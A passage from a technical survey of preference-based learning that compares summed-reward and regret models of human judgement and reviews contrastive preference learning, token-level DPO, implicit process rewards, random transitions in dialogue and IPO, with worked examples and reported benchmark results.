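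Gambles create a further difficulty, because preferences based on reward may not show which action is better. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal chances. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, a person who always picks the segment with the higher reward will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. In principle, one could infer the size of the prize from how often people choose the segment with the lower reward. But under the logistic model, they would choose the safe segment over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons for a prize of 11 and once in 8,000 for a prize of 9, and no realistic data set could distinguish these rates.

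### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Methods based on summed reward nevertheless work well in practice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The summed-reward and regret models both have the form σ(Σ₁ g − Σ₂ g), where g is a function of the state and action that the developer fits to the data. If people judge by regret, the fitted g approximates A*, even if the developer calls it a reward and trains a policy to maximise it.

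With an exact A*, this mistake is harmless. The ordinary advantage is never above zero, so an agent that receives A* as its reward can earn at most zero in total, which it does by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as for the true reward. On average over outcomes, A* equals the true reward after shaping with Φ = V*. It makes learning easy because the immediate reward already reflects all later consequences, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. Hejna and colleagues proved that the soft-optimal policy is also unchanged.

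A fitted advantage contains errors, and the undetermined constant can then lead to bad policies when the advantage is used as a reward. If any loop in the environment has a positive total, the best policy for the fitted function repeats it forever. If all loops have negative totals, the policy moves towards a terminal state, even when ending the task is undesirable. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including segments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step. This pushes the highest fitted advantage in each state towards zero. In 30 small grid worlds, the change greatly improved policies trained on the fitted advantage as a reward.

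A simpler remedy is to always take the action with the highest fitted advantage instead of treating the function as a reward. Adding a constant to the function doesn't change that choice, and no reinforcement learning is necessary. In tests on 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward, but choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage beat both.

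Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to chatbots. Developers fit a reward to comparisons of single replies, then train the model to maximise the reward of each reply separately, even though a conversation has many turns. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, for which the researchers find no justification. If the fitted function is an advantage, the practice makes sense, because an advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation. The algorithm is identical under both readings, so its success is not evidence for one over the other. Under the advantage reading, annotators would also have the difficult task of judging how each reply affects the best possible continuation of the conversation.

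### Contrastive preference learning

If preferences reveal advantages, one could fit an advantage function and derive a policy from it. But a freely fitted network would not obey the rule that exp(A*/α) sums to one in every state. Hejna and colleagues avoided the problem by using the identity A* = α log π*, derived above, to replace the advantage with the policy. For a preferred segment (marked +) and a rejected one (marked −), the regret model becomes

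σ( α Σ γ^t log π*(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − α Σ γ^t log π*(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) ).

Replacing π* with a trainable policy π_θ and maximising the likelihood gives the loss of contrastive preference learning (CPL):

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) ) ].

Training on this loss requires no reward function, value function or new rollouts from the agent. The method sums the log-probabilities of the actions in each segment and raises the preferred segment's sum relative to the other's.

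The same substitution does not work with summed reward. When transitions are deterministic, the path-consistency equation from the section on sequential decisions gives the discounted reward of a segment as α Σ γ^t log π*(a_t|s_t), plus the value of its first state, minus the discounted value of its last. These state values are unknown, and unlike β log Z(x) in DPO, they cancel between two segments only in special cases, such as when the segments share both their first and last states. Advantages already have the value of each state subtracted, so CPL can compare segments whatever states they start and end in.

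Hejna and colleagues call a function A "consistent" if it is the optimal advantage function for some reward, and prove that CPL always learns a consistent advantage function. Setting v = 0 in the result of Cao and colleagues shows that a policy π is optimal for the reward α log π, and that this reward is its own advantage function.

The guarantee holds for any policy that gives every action some probability, even an untrained one, so it does not show that the reward is the one people have in mind.

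A second theorem shows that CPL recovers π* if people follow the regret model and the data contain unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments. The published proof sums over the possible last actions of a segment, which works as written only without discounting. A shorter argument works with or without discounting. When two segments differ only in their last action, how often people prefer one to the other determines the difference between the two actions' advantages in the segments' last state. These differences, together with the rule that probabilities add up to one, determine the policy in every state.

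The theorem also assumes that people measure regret against a soft-optimal policy with the same temperature as the developer's. The delivery study tested ordinary regret, which is zero for any optimal action. Under soft regret with α = 1, if the only two available actions are equally good, each has an advantage of −log 2, or about −0.69. The study's evidence therefore applies to CPL only if α is small compared with the differences in value between actions.

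### One-step segments and unequal lengths

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case. If a segment has one step and the task then ends, Q* is the reward and A*(s,a) = r(s,a) − V*(s). When both segments start in the same state, V*(s) cancels, and the regret model becomes σ(r(s,a⁺) − r(s,a⁻)), the Bradley-Terry model. With a KL penalty, the advantage is β log(π*/π_ref), and substituting this gives DPO's loss. Both models therefore fit comparisons of single replies to one prompt equally well, so researchers cannot use such comparisons to tell whether people judge by reward or by regret.

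Comparing replies to different prompts could distinguish the summed-reward model from the regret model. Suppose one reply has a reward of 1 where the best achievable value is 1.2, and another has a reward of 2 where the best achievable value is 5. The summed-reward model predicts that most people prefer the second reply, while the regret model predicts that most prefer the first, because it falls short of the best achievable value by 0.2 rather than 3.

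A segment's length affects its score in CPL. As shown earlier, soft advantages average −α times the policy's entropy, so with a finite set of actions each extra step tends to lower the sum. Suppose every state offers two equally good actions and α = 1. The soft advantages add up to −2.08 over three steps and −3.47 over five, although both segments are optimal and would score zero under ordinary regret. CPL's model predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer the shorter segment.

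Knox and colleagues assume segments of equal length, and CPL's experiments also used a fixed length. Equal lengths remove the bias against long segments, but a related bias remains. A step through a state with four equally good actions lowers a segment's score by 1.39, while a step through a state with only one possible action leaves it unchanged. Adding a reference policy changes the direction of the bias. Each step then raises the score by β KL(π*‖π_ref) on average if π* produced the behaviour, and lowers it by β KL(π_ref‖π*) if the reference policy did.

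### Several policies with the same loss

The convergence theorem needs unlimited data. With finite data, many policies can have the same lowest loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which people have compared only actions 1 and 2 and split evenly between them. The loss depends only on the ratio of action 1's probability to action 2's. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore have the same loss, though the second gives 80% of its probability to action 3, which nobody has judged. If everyone had preferred action 1, the loss would keep falling as the ratio grew, and no policy with positive probabilities for both actions would minimise it.

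The same thing happens whenever the possible combinations of state and action greatly outnumber the comparisons, as they usually do. To discourage unjudged actions, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1:

−log σ( α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − λ α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) ).

In the original loss, raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount has no effect. With λ below 1, the same increase lowers the loss, so training favours policies that give more probability to the actions in the data. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a loss of 0.88 and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 1.43. Without the regulariser, both have a loss of 0.69.

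The drawback is that the minimum moves even when data are plentiful. In the two-action example from the section on sequential decisions, the right policy is (0.731, 0.269), but with λ = 0.5, unlimited data would lead to about (0.75, 0.25). This error is small compared with putting 80 per cent of the probability on an untested action.

### Tests on robot tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, in which a robot arm performs actions such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50 per cent, recorded 2,500 attempts with each, and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. They labelled the segments without human input, using estimates of Q* and V* from a separate oracle policy with a 100 per cent success rate to work out which segment had the lower regret.

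The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward function to the preferences and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data. Given numerical descriptions of the scene and one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. Given camera images, it did about as well as P-IQL on most tasks. When the data included comparisons between all pairs of segments, CPL did best on four of the six image tasks and tied on another. Training on images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, and CPL used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of fresh experience, and was very sensitive to the weight on the KL penalty.

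Labels computed from regret satisfy CPL's main assumption by construction, so these results test the algorithm but not whether people choose by regret. The comparison with P-IQL is still reasonably fair, because P-IQL in effect learned an advantage and used it as a reward, which preserves the optimal policy.

CPL had mixed results with real human preferences in the next test, which used simulated walking and hopping robots from the D4RL benchmark. Each data set had only 100 or 500 human comparisons. Because CPL benefits from many comparisons, the researchers first trained a model to predict people's choices between whole segments and used it to label more pairs. They also compared CPL with the Preference Transformer, which learns a reward with the type of network used in language models. Higher scores are better.

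| Data set | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly on one data set and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it lost because a single person labelled that set by a rule planned in advance, which may not match regret. They may be right, but that would mean CPL is fragile when raters depart from its model.

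### Which policy produced the behaviour

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that CPL doesn't use regret in the usual sense. CPL uses the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which assumes the agent will behave optimally after taking action a. They define regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s,a), where π is the policy that produced the segment. A poor policy may follow a good action with bad ones. A learner that doesn't know which policy produced the segment may attribute the bad result to chance in the environment, an error Cho, Ju and colleagues call likelihood mismatch.

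The correction has an exact form. By the identity used for the soft Bellman equations, following π for one step and acting optimally afterwards costs α KL(π‖π*) in the state where the agent does so. If it continues to follow π, it pays this cost in every later state:

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α E[ Σ_{l≥1} γ^l KL( π(·|s_l) ‖ π*(·|s_l) ) ],

where the average is over the states that π reaches after the agent takes action a in state s. Write D for the expected sum on the right, without the factor α. The negative regret of an action is then

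Q^π(s,a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a|s) − α D.

The first term is CPL's score. The second lowers the score of an action if the policy that produced it later behaves differently from π*. In training, the second term moves the learned policy towards the policies that produced preferred segments and away from those that produced rejected ones.

Computing D exactly would require rerunning the old policies from every step, so Cho and colleagues approximate it from the next few actions in the same segment. With no look-ahead, the method reduces to CPL. If nobody recorded which policy produced a segment, they assume it took the observed actions with probability 1.

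They tested the method, PPL, on the same six robot tasks, again with oracle labels. One dataset came from policies with a 50 per cent success rate, and the other also included policies with a 20 per cent success rate. The percentages below are the reported success rates averaged over the six tasks, and "imitation" means copying the preferred segments.

| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
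| One success rate, all pairs compared | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One success rate, few comparisons | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed success rates, all pairs compared | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed success rates, few comparisons | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and data, and beat P-IQL in 14. Assumed policy labels worked almost as well as real ones when the data came from policies with the same success rate, but much worse when the success rates were mixed, so information about the policy seems to help.

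More surprisingly, CPL scores below plain imitation in every row. Cho and colleagues note that their labels may be noisier than those in the original experiments, because they did not retrain the oracle's value estimates on the recorded data. If that explains the difference, CPL's earlier success depended on unusually clean labels.

Their definition has a problem as an account of human judgement, because a rater sees a clip, not the policy behind it. Adding up V* − Q^π over a segment also counts some mistakes more than once. Suppose a policy is certain to make one mistake in a three-step segment, the mistake lowers the return by 1, and there is no discounting. The total regret is 1 if the mistake comes at the first step but 3 if it comes at the last, because Q^π for the first two steps already includes the mistake to come. The optimal advantage counts it once in either case. The method may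 still work well for learning from mixed data, even if it doesn't describe how people compare segments.

### Mistaken beliefs

People can also be wrong about the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. The person therefore prefers a segment in which the robot moves left. A learner that has a correct model of the grid and assumes the person shares it will infer that the left edge itself is rewarding. CPL would copy the mistake more directly and learn to go left, because its loss contains no model of the environment.

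Marklund and Van Roy propose that people compare the "bootstrapped return",

Σ r(s,a) + V(last state),

where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. Fitting r and V separately assigns the mistake to V and leaves r as a description of what the person wants. In chess, for example, a person may prefer games in which their side captures the queen. The model can attribute this to a belief that the capture helps to win, without making captures a goal. The approach also works if people really do compare summed rewards, since V can be zero everywhere. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice.

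The bootstrapped return gives the same predictions as regret when beliefs are correct, transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting and both segments start in the same state, because V*(first state) then cancels. The method separates goals from beliefs, but it produces a reward function, so the developer still has to train a policy on it, a step that CPL removes.

### Training raters to fit the model

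In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to give preferences that fit a chosen model, instead of looking for the model that fits people best. They used the delivery game again and randomly assigned participants to different ways of giving preferences.

Showing people each segment's summed reward or regret made their choices agree more with whichever number they saw, with about 40 people in each group. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could compute those numbers would already know the reward. The researchers then taught people to work out one of the numbers, which also had a clear effect for both models, with 10 people per group. Training people in regret led to better learned rewards, but training them in summed reward led to worse ones, which the researchers attribute to the summed-reward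 model's failure to identify the optimal policy.

A developer would need the training to carry over to new tasks. To test this, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. Those trained in summed reward still followed their rule more closely than an untrained group did, but those trained in regret did not. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the rule, so fatigue may be the reason. They also had less room to improve because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well, a finding that supports the original delivery study.

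The simplest intervention, tested with nine people per group, was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, including by luck. Their choices moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model. With ten people per group, the finding may not be reliable, but it suggests that designers can't easily predict how raters will interpret a question.

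These experiments suggest that the same person, with the same rewards in mind, may follow either model, judging outcomes or decisions depending on the instructions. All the evidence comes from small groups playing grid games with known rewards. For language models, the choice of model has mattered little so far because raters mostly compare single replies to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when training uses judgements of longer conversations.

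## From whole responses to tokens, 2024

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action, but a language model writes its response one token at a time. PPO works with individual tokens, estimating the value of unfinished text and applying the KL penalty at every token, although the reward model scores only finished responses. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO with each token as an action. The loss stays the same, but each token now has its own implicit reward. The new derivation also adds an assumption that fails when users or search engines add unpredictable text to the conversation.

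### The derivation with tokens

In the token-level decision process, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is the old text with the new token added. Rewards are not discounted, and the process ends with a special end-of-text token, after which V* is zero. Any token can receive a reward. A reward model that scores whole responses is the special case where the last token receives all of the reward.

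With a KL penalty, as shown earlier, the soft advantage Q*(s,a) − V*(s) equals β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Token a leads to one certain state s′, so Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(s′), and therefore

β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right side is the true reward after potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. Now write this equation for each token of a response and add them up. The values of the intermediate states cancel, as in path consistency learning, which leaves

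Σ r(s,a) = V*(x) + Σ β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ).

V*(x) is the same quantity as the earlier β log Z(x), and it again cancels between two responses to the same prompt. The remaining expression is DPO's formula, with the log-probability of each response written as a sum over its tokens.

In a token-level version of the three-response example, response 1 is the single token A, response 2 is B C, and response 3 is B D. The reference policy starts with A or B with equal probability, and after B it writes C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. Responses 1, 2 and 3 receive rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at their last token, and β = 1. Working backwards from the last token gives V* = log(0.6e + 0.4e²) = 1.523 after B and V* = 1.027 at the prompt.

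| Token | Reward | V* before | V* after | Implicit reward | π_ref | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.027 | 0 | −1.027 | 0.5 | 0.179 |
| B | 0 | 1.027 | 1.523 | 0.496 | 0.5 | 0.821 |
| C | 1 | 1.523 | 0 | −0.523 | 0.6 | 0.356 |
| D | 2 | 1.523 | 0 | 0.477 | 0.4 | 0.644 |

B has a reward of 0 but a positive implicit reward, because it makes a good ending more likely. C has a reward of 1 but a negative implicit reward, because the average reward available after B was higher than 1. The implicit rewards add up to −0.027 for B C and 0.973 for B D, the same as for the whole responses.

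Rafailov and colleagues proved that implicit rewards of this form can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping, if both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end.

### Logits as Q-values

For each possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The soft-optimal policy is also a softmax, of Q*/β, if Q* includes the term β log π_ref for the current token. One can therefore multiply a model's logits by β, call the results Q(s,a), and compute V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β). The reward for which the model is optimal is then

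r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V(s′).

The paper's subtitle accordingly describes a language model as "secretly a Q-function". Earlier proofs that rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one required a discount factor below one. The new proof instead works backwards from the ends of texts and requires a process that never returns to the same state. Text generation meets this condition because each new token makes the text longer.

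The claim is weaker than it sounds because it holds for every language model, including one with random weights, just as every policy in contrastive preference learning is optimal for some reward. The logits also don't determine a single Q-function. Adding a constant c to all the logits after some piece of text leaves the policy unchanged, but it raises the reward of every possible next token by βc and lowers the reward of the previous token by the same amount. The log-ratios don't change, so they are safer to interpret, though whether they reflect anyone's preferences depends on the training.

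### Early evidence

To see whether DPO gives credit to the right tokens, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summarisation data. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. Then they coloured each token by its implicit reward. The false salary and job level stood out, while the other tokens kept about the same colours. Two more examples, with the false details "busted knee" and "iPhone", gave similar results. The evidence is only qualitative, and the researchers call for larger studies.

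A second test used beam search, which develops several texts in parallel and keeps the k most probable after each token. Rearranging the sum above for an unfinished text gives

Σ [ r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) ] + V*(last state) = V*(x) + β Σ log π*(a|s).

Searching for the most probable text under π* is thus the same as searching for the text with the highest reward, with added terms for its likelihood under the reference policy and the expected value of what follows. Other methods train a separate value network to guide such a search. On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, beam search with five beams raised the DPO models' win rates against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. With more beams, the win rates fell and the summaries became far longer. One 20-beam output summarised a post and then began copying it.

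The researchers plausibly interpret the decline as a sign of over-optimising a learned reward. A PPO model showed the same pattern, improving with two beams and getting worse with more. But beam search changes the output of any language model, so measuring how much of the gain came from the reward DPO learned would require running the same test on the reference model.

They also used the token-level view to explain why DPO training often makes preferred responses less likely, a problem that is best grouped with the limits of networks and data.

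### Implicit rewards as process rewards

Mathematics is a harder test because one can check which step of a solution went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, but labelling steps is expensive. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed training a reward model on whole solutions, with the reward written as β log(π/π_ref), and then computing the running total of this reward after each step.

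They proved that the running total has an exact meaning. Let r̂(y) be the implicit reward of a finished solution, and let q be the running total after some opening steps. Then

q = β log E[ exp( r̂(y)/β ) ],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy would finish the solution. The reason is that exp(r̂(y)/β) is just π(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging this ratio over the endings, weighted by π_ref, leaves the ratio for the opening. In the example, the running total after B is 0.496. The plain average of the two finished totals is 0.373 and the larger one is 0.973, and q always lies between these two kinds of estimate.

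Yuan and colleagues argue that sampling tends to make the average too low and the maximum too high, so q should be more accurate than either. But the identity holds for any pair of language models, trained or not. It means that the running total agrees with the model's own scores for finished solutions, and those scores may be wrong.

They trained scorers on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then tested each scorer by having it choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem from three other models. A DPO-trained scorer reached an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent. Their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by completing the solution from that point many times, reached 47.8 per cent and needed about 39 times as much computation as a cross-entropy version of the implicit reward. Using the log-probability from the original Llama model alone, with no reward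 training on these data, gave 45.8 per cent. A single solution averaged about 39 per cent, so more than half of the DPO-trained scorer's gain was available without the new training.

The scorers also performed poorly as policies. The original model solved 45.2 per cent of the problems on its own, but the DPO-trained scorer solved only 25.8 per cent. If the scorer's log-ratios ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones everywhere, sampling from it should give more correct answers than sampling from the original model. The log-ratios must therefore be wrong for many texts outside the data, including much of what the trained model writes.

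Another problem with the cross-entropy version is that it treats the implicit reward as the log-odds that a solution is correct, even though exp(r̂/β) must average one under the reference policy. Suppose half of the reference policy's solutions to a problem are correct and all of these get the same score. That score can be at most β log 2. At the β of 0.05 used in the experiments, this is 0.035, which corresponds to a probability of 51 per cent. The model can still rank solutions, but its scores can't give accurate probabilities for every solution. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because they don't depend on a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards.

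### Tests of token credit in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the results looked less favourable to the implicit reward. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained several scorers on Math-Shepherd's public data and again had them pick the best solution. The implicit reward averaged 49.6 per cent, below Math-Shepherd's 53.8 and even below a majority vote, at 50.2. It did better than Math-Shepherd on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution. Its F1 scores with two base models were 30.9 and 32.5, against 21.8 and 27.8 for Math-Shepherd. (F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions.) A new method, which assumes that a solution is only as good as its worst step, did better than both, with 37.6 and 40.2.

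Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, blame a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total reward for a finished solution, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well. In the small example, if people have compared only responses 1 and 3, the data fix a reward gap of 2 between A and B D. One policy that fits leaves the probabilities after B unchanged and gives A probability 0.119, so D's implicit reward is 0. Another gives D probability 0.9 after B and A probability 0.233, so D's implicit reward is 0.81. Comparisons with response 2 would determine D's reward. With unlimited data on every response, the token rewards are unique, because the probabilities of whole responses determine those of the tokens, but real data contain very few of the possible endings for any piece of text.

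Their remedy keeps the log-ratio but trains its running average at every token to predict whether the solution will end up correct. The credit for a token is then the change in the running total, not in the average. The table gives ProcessBench scores for three ways of training the same log-ratio.

| Base model | DPO on pairs | Cross-entropy on whole solutions | Every token trained |
|---|---|---|---|
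| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The improvement is much smaller when the task is to pick the best finished solution. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 46.8 and both older methods scored 46.7. This fits the diagnosis, since the older methods do train the totals for finished solutions.

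The softmax gives implicit rewards a second weakness. If training makes "yes" more likely, other tokens must lose probability, and "sure" is likely to be among them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a few handwritten replies to train scorers to prefer agreement over disagreement. On paraphrases of those replies, the implicit reward scored the right reply higher only about 2 per cent of the time, far below chance. An ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, was right every time. With real preference data the gap was smaller, but implicit rewards still did worse on paraphrased and translated replies. They did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit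 Reward Model* (2024) had already found that DPO's implicit reward consistently underperformed a separate reward model.

Token rewards have had modest success as a training signal. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, updated an implicit reward model during reinforcement learning and reported an average gain of 15.1 per cent over the supervised model. That gain includes any improvement that training on final-answer correctness alone would have produced. Gao and colleagues compared this method, PRIME, with GRPO using final answers alone. PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher on the two Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on the two Llama models. GRPO with credit from Gao and colleagues' own token-trained model scored higher than GRPO with final answers alone on all four models, by 0.1 to 2.8 points.

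For ordinary preference data, *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) used the token-level formula to give sentences different weights. GPT-4 scored each sentence for qualities such as correctness and clarity, and the method multiplied the implicit rewards of the sentence's tokens by those scores. On Arena-Hard, a test of instruction-following, this raised the win rate from DPO's 29.4 to 30.3 per cent for one model and from 25.9 to 27.0 per cent for another. The margins of error were about 2 points, so these gains could be due to chance. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies the same kind of token reward to machine translation.

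### Random transitions

Everything so far relies on each token having one certain result. When an action can lead to several states, Q*(s,a) contains the average of V* over those states, whereas the next equation in the sum contains V* of the state that actually came up. The two no longer cancel. With E[V*(s_{t+1})] for the average after action a_t, the sum becomes

Σ r = V*(s_1) + Σ β log( π*/π_ref ) + Σ_t ( V*(s_{t+1}) − E[V*(s_{t+1})] ).

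The last term measures luck, meaning how much better the new states were than the agent could have expected. Two runs from the same prompt have the same V*(s_1), but this last term can differ between them.

Suppose an agent has only one available action, which leads by chance to a later reward of either 2 or 0. If people compare total reward, they prefer the lucky run with probability σ(2) = 0.88. DPO's formula predicts 0.5, because the agent had no choice in either run and so all the log-ratios are zero. The regret model also predicts 0.5, because neither run contains a worse decision than the other. In general, DPO's formula stays correct in a random environment if people judge by regret, because the log-ratios are advantages, which already average over luck.

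If people do judge by total reward, the error can damage the policy. Suppose that after the lucky or unlucky event the agent has two equally good actions, that the reference policy takes each half the time, and that the data pair lucky runs with unlucky ones. The best policy also takes each action half the time. With β = 1, though, DPO's loss is lowest if the agent takes one of them 89 per cent of the time after bad luck (0.67, against 0.69 for the best policy). This is because the loss falls as unlucky runs become less probable. The agent can't change its luck, so it can reduce the average log-probability of those runs only by making one of the two actions rare, and the choice of which is arbitrary.

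### Dialogue and tools

Rafailov and colleagues suggested extending DPO to multi-turn conversations and to agents that browse the web before answering. They expected that training on an agent's full record could teach it how best to explore. In both settings, however, part of the text comes from users or web pages rather than the model. Suppose two conversations begin with the same request for technical support, and the chatbot asks the same question in each. One user pastes in the error message, and the other replies that it still doesn't work. The first conversation will probably end better, and a rater who compares the two may credit the chatbot for the user's help.

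Tools such as calculators don't cause this problem, because they always return the same answer to the same input. Randomness in the trained system itself is also harmless. Rafailov and colleagues extended their derivation to image generators, which turn noise into a picture in many small random steps, by treating each step as an action of the policy. Users and search results do cause the problem, because their randomness isn't part of the policy.

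*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies DPO's sum of log-ratios to an agent's actions and requires only that both runs begin with the same task. Its equation is consistent if one defines the step rewards as the log-ratios. But when observations are random, the log-ratios generally don't add up to the environment's reward, even up to a constant, because they omit the effect of that randomness on the reward.

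*AgentRM* (2025) fits the implicit reward to a score for how much of a task the agent completed, and uses the reward's running total as a Q-value. Only the agent's actions contribute to that total. If a search finds nothing useful, the chance of success drops, but the total stays the same until the agent acts again. The total is a reasonable measure of how well the agent is choosing, but it misses some of the most important information for predicting success.

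One remedy is to compare actions instead of whole runs. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, a rater sees two possible actions in the same state, and the loss is

−log σ( α [ log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s) ] ),

where α is a constant that the developer sets. If preferences follow the soft Q*, the value of the shared state cancels, and nothing has to cancel along the way. Random transitions then do no harm, because Q* already averages over them. The method did better than approaches based on a learned reward in a grid world with random moves. The preferences there were partly synthetic and followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the result supports the algebra more than the account of human judgement. Raters would have to judge an action by everything that might follow it, which is difficult in a long conversation. When numerical rewards are available, the method can avoid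 raters by estimating Q-values and generating the comparisons from them.

Another proposal, *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), assigns credit to whole turns in tasks such as tutoring and medical recommendations. It notes that token-level implicit rewards often generalise poorly. Summing these rewards over a turn may average out some of their errors, but it doesn't remove the randomness between turns.

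Developers can also return to a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. A reward model fitted to finished conversations may include the effects of a helpful user, but this is harmless if the raters do compare total reward. During training, the algorithm maximises the policy's average reward over many different users. This requires new conversations with real or simulated users, which DPO was meant to avoid.

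## Preferences that no single reward explains, 2023 to 2026

DPO assumes that some reward explains people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, in which they prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). The assumption fails if people are unanimous, because no finite reward gap gives a probability of 1. It can also fail with three or more responses, for example if most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Using regret instead of reward doesn't help, because it gives the same formula for responses to one prompt.

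### When one response always wins

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that if everybody prefers y₁ to y₂, the optimal policy never produces y₂, however heavily the developer weights the KL penalty. Unanimous preference makes the fitted reward gap r₁ − r₂ infinite. The closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), which is then infinite for every β.

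Small samples are often unanimous even though large groups rarely are. If 80 per cent of people prefer y₁ and three of them vote, all three choose y₁ about half the time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that preference data usually compare each response only once, so nearly every pair looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues ran DPO on three responses with one vote per pair. At every β they tried, the resulting policy always chose the response that had won both its comparisons.

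A separate reward model has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. They expect the problem to be less severe for RLHF in practice, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores moderate. DPO lacks that protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

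### IPO

The cause is the log-odds, which grow without limit as the share p of people who prefer a response approaches 1. Going from 99 to 99.33 per cent adds as much to the reward gap as going from 50 to 60 per cent. Azar and colleagues therefore use p itself. Let μ be the distribution from which the compared responses come, and let

g(y) = Σ μ(y′) P(y preferred to y′)

be the average rate at which y wins. Their method, IPO (identity preference optimisation), maximises

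E_π[g(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

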